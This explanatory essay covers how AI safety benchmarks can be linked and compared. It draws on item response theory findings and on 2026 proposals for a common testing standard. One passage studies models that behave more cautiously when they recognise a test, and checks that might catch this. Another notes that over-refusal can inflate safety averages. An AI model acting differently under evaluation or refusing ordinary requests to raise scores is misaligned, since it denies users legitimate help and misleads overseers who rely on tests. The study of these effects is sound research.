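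A high correlation doesn't prove that a benchmark measures capability, though. Newer models are more capable and have usually had more safety training, so both scores could rise over time for separate reasons. *Safetywashing* also notes that a low correlation is weak evidence about a benchmark's quality. Nobody seems to have repeated the analysis on models from 2025 and 2026, so the finding may not hold for current models or newer benchmarks.

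### Whether safety has one dimension

Researchers have begun to apply item response theory to safety benchmarks, working with individual questions instead of whole benchmarks. Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, gave each model a single "latent safety ability". Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, tested whether one number is enough. They collected answers from up to 192 models on eight benchmarks and estimated each model's ability separately for each benchmark. They then looked for a smaller set of factors that could explain those abilities in the 134 models with complete data.

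One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models and fit the data poorly. Two factors explained 69%, and three explained 77%. The table lists the three factors under the names Fonseca Rivera and colleagues gave them.

| Factor | Benchmarks | What marked the answers |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB; OR-Bench-Hard in the opposite direction | Language models |
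| Truthfulness | TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer | Specialised scoring models |
| Contextual harm | AdvBench and Health-ORSC | A search for set phrases |

OR-Bench-Hard gives higher scores to models that answer harmless questions that look harmful. Models that did well on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench tended to score poorly on it, with correlations between −0.67 and −0.77. A model can therefore raise its average safety score by refusing more of everything, and the average depends on how many benchmarks of each kind someone includes. Truthfulness was almost unrelated to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.01.

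The benchmarks' descriptions don't predict these groups. Five of the eight are supposed to test whether a model refuses harmful requests, but they are spread over all three factors. Linking AdvBench to HarmBench because both test refusal would be another case of the jingle fallacy.

The three factors may reflect how the benchmarks are marked rather than three kinds of safety. As the last column shows, each group of benchmarks is marked differently. AdvBench and Health-ORSC might group together partly because searching for set phrases produces the same errors on both. Marking all eight benchmarks with the same judge would test this. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call the factor names summaries of the pattern, not validated concepts, and say they can't cleanly decide between two factors and three from their data. Either number is enough to reject a single scale for these benchmarks.

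### Links that depend on the scenario

All eight benchmarks use written questions. Tests that put a model in a staged situation may be even harder to link, because behaviour can depend on the details of the situation. For example, o3 and o4-mini ranked in one order in Anthropic's staged scenarios and in the opposite order in OpenAI's. In a formula with one number per model, such a reversal can only count as error.

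Suppose X and Y in the earlier example are staged sabotage tests, scored so that higher is safer, and a fourth model, S, scores 50% on both. Linking the tests through S implies that they are equally hard and that Q is no safer than P, whereas linking them through R implies that Q is 2 units safer. Each link gives an exact answer, so a reader who saw only one wouldn't notice the conflict. Fitting all the models together would make Q about 1 unit safer than P, a result that neither link supports.

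A model may also behave differently when it recognises a test. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every question, the models' estimated ability on HarmBench rose by a median of 1.69 units. With a slope of 1, that would raise a score from 50% to 84%. If R had recognised X but not Y as a test, a shift of that size could explain most of the apparent 2-unit difference in difficulty. The experiment shows how far such a change could move a link, but because the researchers told the models to be cautious, it doesn't show how often models change their behaviour without being told to.

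Item response theory offers a partial check by flagging models with unlikely patterns of answers, such as failing easy questions while passing hard ones, even if their total scores look normal. This check caught at least 80% of the runs in which a model was extra cautious on only some questions, at a threshold that would also flag 10% of ordinary models. It missed most of the runs in which a model was cautious throughout. Comparing the model with its own earlier results caught 84% of those, and the two checks together caught 94% to 97% of all the altered runs. A model trained to avoid detection might still escape both.

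### A short public test as the link

Developers could link their private tests without giving rivals access to the tests or the models. Each developer would run both its private test and one short public test on several of its own models, under an agreed protocol. The public test would then link the private tests as model R did in the example, much as exam boards put a few shared questions in different papers.

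Placing results on one scale could take little testing. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues built a 25-question test for each of their three factors. On models that had not been used to choose the questions, the refusal test ranked models almost as the full benchmarks did, with a correlation of 0.94. But when questions are chosen using so few models, a question can seem to separate them well by chance. In the first version of the analysis, the 25 AdvBench questions that best separated one half of the models kept only 28% of that advantage in the other half. A statistical correction raised this to 68%.

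As with any published test, developers would have to replace the questions regularly, but keep enough old ones in each edition to link it to the last. The public test would also have to measure the same thing as the private tests, so a short test of refusals could not link two companies' tests of sabotage, however many models took it.

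## Proposals in 2026 for a common testing standard

A short public test could link developers' private tests only if every developer ran the same one, so someone would have to choose the test and write its protocol. In 2026, AI companies and governments proposed several ways to organise this kind of work.

### From a forum to a planned authority

Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in 2023. Its aims included promoting safety standards and independent evaluations, according to Campus Technology's *Tech Companies Announce Frontier Model Forum to Address Safe, Responsible AI Development* (2023). The Forum's taxonomy gave members common names for types of evaluation, and its best-practice guide gave advice on running them, but each company kept its own tests.

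In July 2026, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would test the most capable models itself. TechCentral's *The plan to stop AI from breaking the world* describes the proposal. Developers would at first submit models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, models would have to pass them before release in the United States. AI companies would pay for the body, but independent technical experts would hold most of the seats on its board.

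Hassabis based the idea on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices American brokers under government oversight. Within a day, the heads of Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI endorsed the plan, although xAI's Elon Musk called it only a good starting point for discussions. Anthropic's Dario Amodei preferred a federal agency like the one that regulates aviation, with legal power to block unsafe models.

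On September 15, OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body that grew out of Hassabis's proposal, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that the three companies planned to set it up without government oversight by the end of the year or early in 2027. They tentatively called it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

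The companies had first wanted the government involved. That plan stalled when a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the Trump administration, according to *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026). *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) reports that the White House then told the three companies to agree on standards among themselves before it did anything more.

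OpenAI has confirmed the joint work, but the details of the Authority come from a report in The Information that cites unnamed sources. Stan and 李 both rely on that report, and Stan's outlet had not verified it. An October report that the Authority had launched came only from a news aggregator. As of early December 2026, neither the three companies nor a major news outlet appears to have announced a launch, and the Authority does not seem to have published any protocols.

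### What each proposal would fix

On November 9, several governments and AI companies signed the "Paris call for AI safety and security", which commits them to develop common technical standards, according to BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*. Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) adds that developers' non-sensitive results would go into a public directory.

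At the end of the month, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a federal law that would require testing and auditing. Government agencies or licensed organisations would do the testing, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

The table sorts the four proposals by the five layers of agreement, with tasks and protocol combined.

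| Proposal | Phenomenon | Tasks and protocol | Reporting format | Scale or threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's standards body | Cyber, biological and deception risks | The body would run its own tests | Nothing reported | Models would eventually need to pass before US release |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Nothing reported | Support for outside testing before release; the working group is undecided about running tests itself | Rules for reporting safety incidents | Benchmarks to decide which models need evaluation |
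| Amodei's proposed law | Biology, cybersecurity, loss of control and national security | Left to government or licensed testers | Public reports of serious incidents | A regulator could ban a model that was too dangerous |
| Paris call | Malicious use and loss of control | Common technical standards, still to be developed | Public directory of non-sensitive results | Nothing reported |

Most of these proposals concern who does the testing and when. None, as reported, names a set of tasks or a scoring rule. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research organisation, likewise complained that OpenAI's proposal for federal legislation described the override of state laws in much more detail than the measurement methods, threshold definitions or organisations that would do the assessing.

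Hassabis's plan would make results the easiest to compare. If one body runs the same tests on every model, developers need to agree only on access, as with UK AISI's simulated networks. A public directory would help least, because listing scores of 10% and 20% from two different tests together doesn't make them comparable. It would still be useful if each entry recorded the protocol.

The Authority also plans to certify auditors. This would reduce incompetent testing, but even two good auditors can get different results from the same test. In the invented example of three institutes, results from a single run at a randomly chosen institute had a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Suppose a model's average result across all auditors is 3 points too low for approval. If results follow a bell curve with that standard deviation, one auditor would approve the model by mistake about 29% of the time.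 A developer that could hire three auditors and submit only the best result would get approval about 64% of the time. A regulator could prevent this by choosing the auditor itself or by requiring developers to publish every result.

### What laws and pledges require

Existing laws produce more reports but do not make them much easier to compare, because California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice both leave developers to define their own thresholds or risk tiers.

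ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, counts three states with laws about developers' safety frameworks. It wants the federal government to hold each framework to minimum standards. That could make weak frameworks stricter, but two companies could both exceed the minimum with thresholds that don't match. To make the thresholds comparable, the government would have to specify at least some of their parts for every company, such as who gets the model's help and what the comparison group uses instead.

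A developer may also satisfy a reporting law with a document that has little effect on its decisions. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. He takes this as evidence that a company will submit one document for the law and keep another "for real". Having two documents doesn't prove that, since a law may require different information. But a reader comparing companies needs to know which document each company uses to decide whether to release a model.

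In September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement. It is mostly about internal controls, such as those meant to stop models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways. The signatories agreed to hire an external auditor by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum standards for the controls by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

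An auditor can confirm that a company monitors its agents, but need not measure how often those agents misbehave to do so. Business Standard's *Industry experts call for India-specific AI safety rules, not US model* (2026) reports that the accord's signatories also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord could therefore still lead to common tests.

### The case for agreeing now

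Supporters of early standards can point out that the company being tested now usually chooses the test. The company also decides what the score means, and it can improve its model on the test before publishing the score and leave out other results. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that five leading developers had published fuller safety frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that the frameworks sometimes lacked numerical thresholds and genuinely independent audits.

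A common test would remove much of this freedom, but outsiders can remove some of it in other ways. Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outside experts who work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. They could see results that the company had not planned to publish and say whether the testers had tried hard to get the model's best performance. STREAM asks developers to report that effort, but readers can't easily check it. Mowshowitz writes, however, that developers have not given the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. Evaluators at two companies would also still be looking at different sets of tests.

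Governments have a more urgent reason to want common tests, because some already make decisions about individual models. ARI says the Trump administration regularly blocks releases based on criteria it has not specified. According to TechCentral, Hassabis published his plan about a month after the shutdown of Claude Fable 5 showed that the US government could switch off a leading model overnight.

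If officials relied on developers' own scores for such decisions, they would reward weak testing. A model's score can depend heavily on its tools, as o3-mini's did on SWE-bench Verified. If a regulator restricted every model that scored above 50% on a dangerous-capability test, a developer could avoid the restriction by not building better tools, while a rival that tested more carefully might have to delay an equally capable model. Stricter thresholds would not solve this problem, so the regulator would have to run the test itself or set a minimum effort for elicitation.

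Standards could also speed up research, as DARPA's did in speech recognition, by helping safety researchers tell which training methods reduce harmful behaviour. This depends on a good measure, because teams competing on a poor one would make fast progress towards the wrong goal.

AILuminate, a shared safety benchmark from MLCommons, a consortium of companies and academics, already covers several of the layers. It tests how chatbots respond to prompts in a fixed list of hazard categories. MLCommons keeps some of the prompts hidden, uses automated judges, and sets most grades by comparing a model's rate of unsafe answers with that of a reference based on openly available models.

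Using a reference model removes some of the test effect. If a model gives unsafe answers to 2% of prompts and the reference model to 4%, the ratio is 0.5. A stricter judge that doubled both rates would leave the ratio the same, but a judge that was unusually harsh on one model's style would change it.

### Crash tests and company accounts

Car safety is an encouraging precedent for common tests. The US government began publishing crash-test results for new cars in the late 1970s. It drove the cars into a barrier at 35 mph, 5 mph above the speed the legal standard required, and measured the forces on dummies inside. Buyers could then compare cars of similar weight from different manufacturers without relying on the manufacturers' own tests.

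Car manufacturers did not have to agree on a crash test first, because the government could buy a car from a dealer and crash it. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an insurer-funded research organisation, could do the same and began its own series of crash tests in 1995. Evaluators can likewise test AI models once they are on sale, but to test a model before release or without its safeguards, they still need the developer's permission or a law that gives them access.

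Crash testers also had two kinds of knowledge that AI evaluators mostly lack. Researchers had studied for decades how much force injures a human body, so crash testers knew what a dummy's readings meant. They could then compare the test results with road deaths. The Insurance Institute reports that drivers of cars rated "good" in its 1995 test are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars rated "poor".

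Nobody can check a bioweapons test against real cases, because no AI-assisted biological catastrophe has happened. Laboratory trials with novices are the nearest substitute, and the largest so far was too small to produce a clear result. Cyber tests are easier to check because evaluators can compare scores with attacks on real software.

Crash testing also shows how companies respond to a fixed test. In 2012, the Insurance Institute introduced a test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits the barrier. Three of the first 11 cars earned one of the top two ratings. Manufacturers redesigned their cars, and ratings improved. The Institute later ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating on the driver's side, and only one did equally well. The redesigns had made drivers safer, but the ratings overstated how much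 safer the cars had become for everyone else, so the Institute added a passenger-side test.

Company accounts are a closer match for AI today, because companies produce the figures themselves and outsiders check them. American companies had published accounts for decades, largely by methods they chose themselves, before Congress gave a federal agency power over accounting rules in the 1930s. The agency left most of the detailed work to the accounting profession, which had many years of existing practice to standardise and revised the rules repeatedly. The present rule-making body, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, dates from 1973.

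The choice of accounting rules can turn a reported profit into a loss. When the German company Daimler-Benz listed its shares in New York in 1993, it had to restate its results under American rules. For that year it reported a profit of 615 million marks under German rules and a loss of about 1.8 billion under American ones. With the American figure, investors could compare Daimler with an American car maker, even though the two countries still calculated profit differently.

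AI developers could likewise publish one result under a common protocol alongside results from their own tests. The comparison with accounting is limited, though, because profit depends partly on conventions, such as when to record a loss. A standard-setter can therefore settle many accounting disputes by choosing a convention, but doing so can't settle whether a model would help someone build a weapon.

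### The case against fixing the tests

Few of the arguments against a common testing standard apply to standardizing reporting formats, but several are serious objections to standardizing tasks and thresholds.

If all developers use the same test, its faults affect all their results. If regulators had required R-Judge, a model that answered "unsafe" to everything could have outscored several real models. A required test of single prompts would have missed the encouragement of delusions that Anthropic found in long conversations. These examples show that a widely used test can look reasonable until somebody studies it closely, though they don't show that every current test is bad.

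Developers would also train their models to do well on whatever test a regulator required, as car makers did when they strengthened the driver's side. Keeping the questions secret prevents models from memorising them, but a developer can still learn what kinds of question to expect, and will learn quickly if it submits a new model every few months. Mowshowitz similarly doubts that anyone could write the requirements for risk reports in Amodei's proposed law so that a determined company would find them difficult to game.

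A common test also gives every team the same blind spots. Suppose a model has a dangerous fault, and any one well-designed test has a 30% chance of revealing it. If five teams use five independently designed tests, the chance that at least one team finds the fault is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If all five use the same test, the chance stays close to 30%, because repeating a test that isn't suited to revealing the fault won't help. The real advantage of using different tests is smaller, because teams read the same research and have similar ideas. OpenAI seems to accept the general argument. According to ITPro, when it gave four outside organisations access to its models, it said it wanted a mix of expertise and approaches, and it asked one of them, Transluce, to find out what OpenAI's own alignment evaluations were missing.

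A common standard may miss problems specific to some countries. Business Standard quotes Indian technology executives who object to copying an American model. Amit Khanna of the accounting firm Grant Thornton Bharat wants any commitment to cover reliability across India's languages and cultures. The joint tests by government institutes give him some support, since their automated judge was much less reliable in Telugu than in some other languages. A country that adopted a test developed in English would need to check the judge's reliability in its own languages before trusting the scores.

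Finally, a standard may be hard to change once laws, contracts and long-running datasets depend on it. Psychologists raised this objection when funders required four questionnaires. A legal threshold could be harder to change than a funder's requirement, because a company that has passed the old test has a reason to oppose a new one.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which has tested more developers' models than most organisations, wants to work with developers on best practice that could later inform formal standards, but has not asked for compulsory ones. The Institute's paper *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development*, published on October 12, 2026, says that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices used to manage its risks. The Institute's position is some evidence that the field isn't ready for a fixed test, but it also has a reason not to seek powers over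 developers, because it depends on their cooperation for access to unreleased models.

### Standards that change

Supporters can reply that a standard doesn't have to be permanent. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (2025) notes that international standards bodies review and update their documents every few years. The Insurance Institute added a passenger-side test when it found that testing only the driver's side was not enough.

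A few years is too long to wait before reviewing a test of AI capabilities. UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks models can complete doubles every 4.7 months. At that rate, the tasks at the limit of models' abilities would become about 200 times as long in three years. A test that the best model could barely pass at the start would be far too easy well before its first review. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative also points out that international standards record practices developed over decades, while AI evaluators have had only a few years.

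A standards body could revise its tests every few months, but each revision would interrupt comparisons with earlier models. It could limit the disruption by running several models on both versions of a test and by keeping some questions the same, as exam boards do. Developers would then have to keep old models available for testing, including versions without safeguards. None of the four proposals, as reported, requires this, though it would probably cost developers much less than testing a new model.

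Frequent revision works better if the law names the organisation that sets the test instead of the test itself. American accounting works roughly this way. The government recognises the Financial Accounting Standards Board's rules, so the board can change a rule without waiting for Congress to pass another law. This reduces the risk of lock-in but gives the organisation a great deal of power over the companies it tests.

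New versions also can't fix a test that never measured the right thing. An improved set of prompts for detecting sycophancy will still give misleading results if developers disagree about which answers are sycophantic. Repeated correction worked for thermometers because experimenters could tell when something was wrong. A standards body could create similar checks by paying independent teams to test the same models in other ways and investigating any disagreement, but it would then have to encourage different tests as well as standardise one.

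### The dispute over who writes the rules

Cohere, a Canadian AI company, objects more to who is leading the effort than to standards themselves. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. In a blog post quoted by The Straits Times, he wrote that everyone agrees AI needs guardrails and that the dispute is about "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting". Cohere later signed the Paris call in November, along with OpenAI and Anthropic, which is consistent with this position because the call includes a commitment to common technical standards. Google and Meta had not signed.

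The founders of a standards body could gain an advantage without being dishonest. Suppose Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each contributed an existing test, and each company's model scored 6 points higher on that company's test than it otherwise would. Each founder's model would then gain an average of 2 points across the three tests, while Cohere's model would gain none. The founders' models could also be at a disadvantage, as OpenAI's may have been in its own scheming scenarios. Either way, Cohere couldn't correct for the effect unless the founders published each model's score on each test.

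The founders would also influence which companies face the tests. According to 李, the Authority would set the benchmarks that determine which models need evaluation. Its planners don't expect to include Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, though these could come under its standards later if their models become capable enough. Some people in the industry fear that such developers would have trouble helping to write rules they would later have to follow. Others might see an advantage in being left out, since testing takes time and money. Either way, leaving out Meta would be a loss for readers comparing models.

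Dave Karpf, who studies the public writings of technology executives, raises a broader objection in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), where he asks whether the AI industry should police itself at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial pressure makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and was preparing to sell shares to the public. This interest gives outsiders a good reason to want the tasks, the scoring rules and the evidence for them made public wherever that is safe, though it doesn't make a proposed test wrong.

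The companies have partly answered these criticisms. Hassabis's plan would exempt start-ups and academic systems, give the board a majority of independent members and include representatives of open-source developers. Amodei wants testing required by law and writes, in a passage Mowshowitz quotes, that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". Unlike both men's proposals, the Authority would reportedly start without government oversight. The companies modeled it on FINRA, which does have that oversight, so the comparison makes the Authority sound more accountable than it would be.

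Money is another source of influence. Hassabis expects industry to provide most of the funding, because testing needs expensive computing power and highly paid experts. A body that relied on voluntary contributions might hesitate to fail a model from one of its largest donors. American accounting had a similar problem, and in 2002, after several major scandals, Congress replaced voluntary contributions to the Financial Accounting Standards Board with compulsory fees on listed companies. Developers could fund AI testing in the same way, with a fee they would owe whether or not their models passed. A compulsory fee would require a law, and the three companies have so far been unable to get one.
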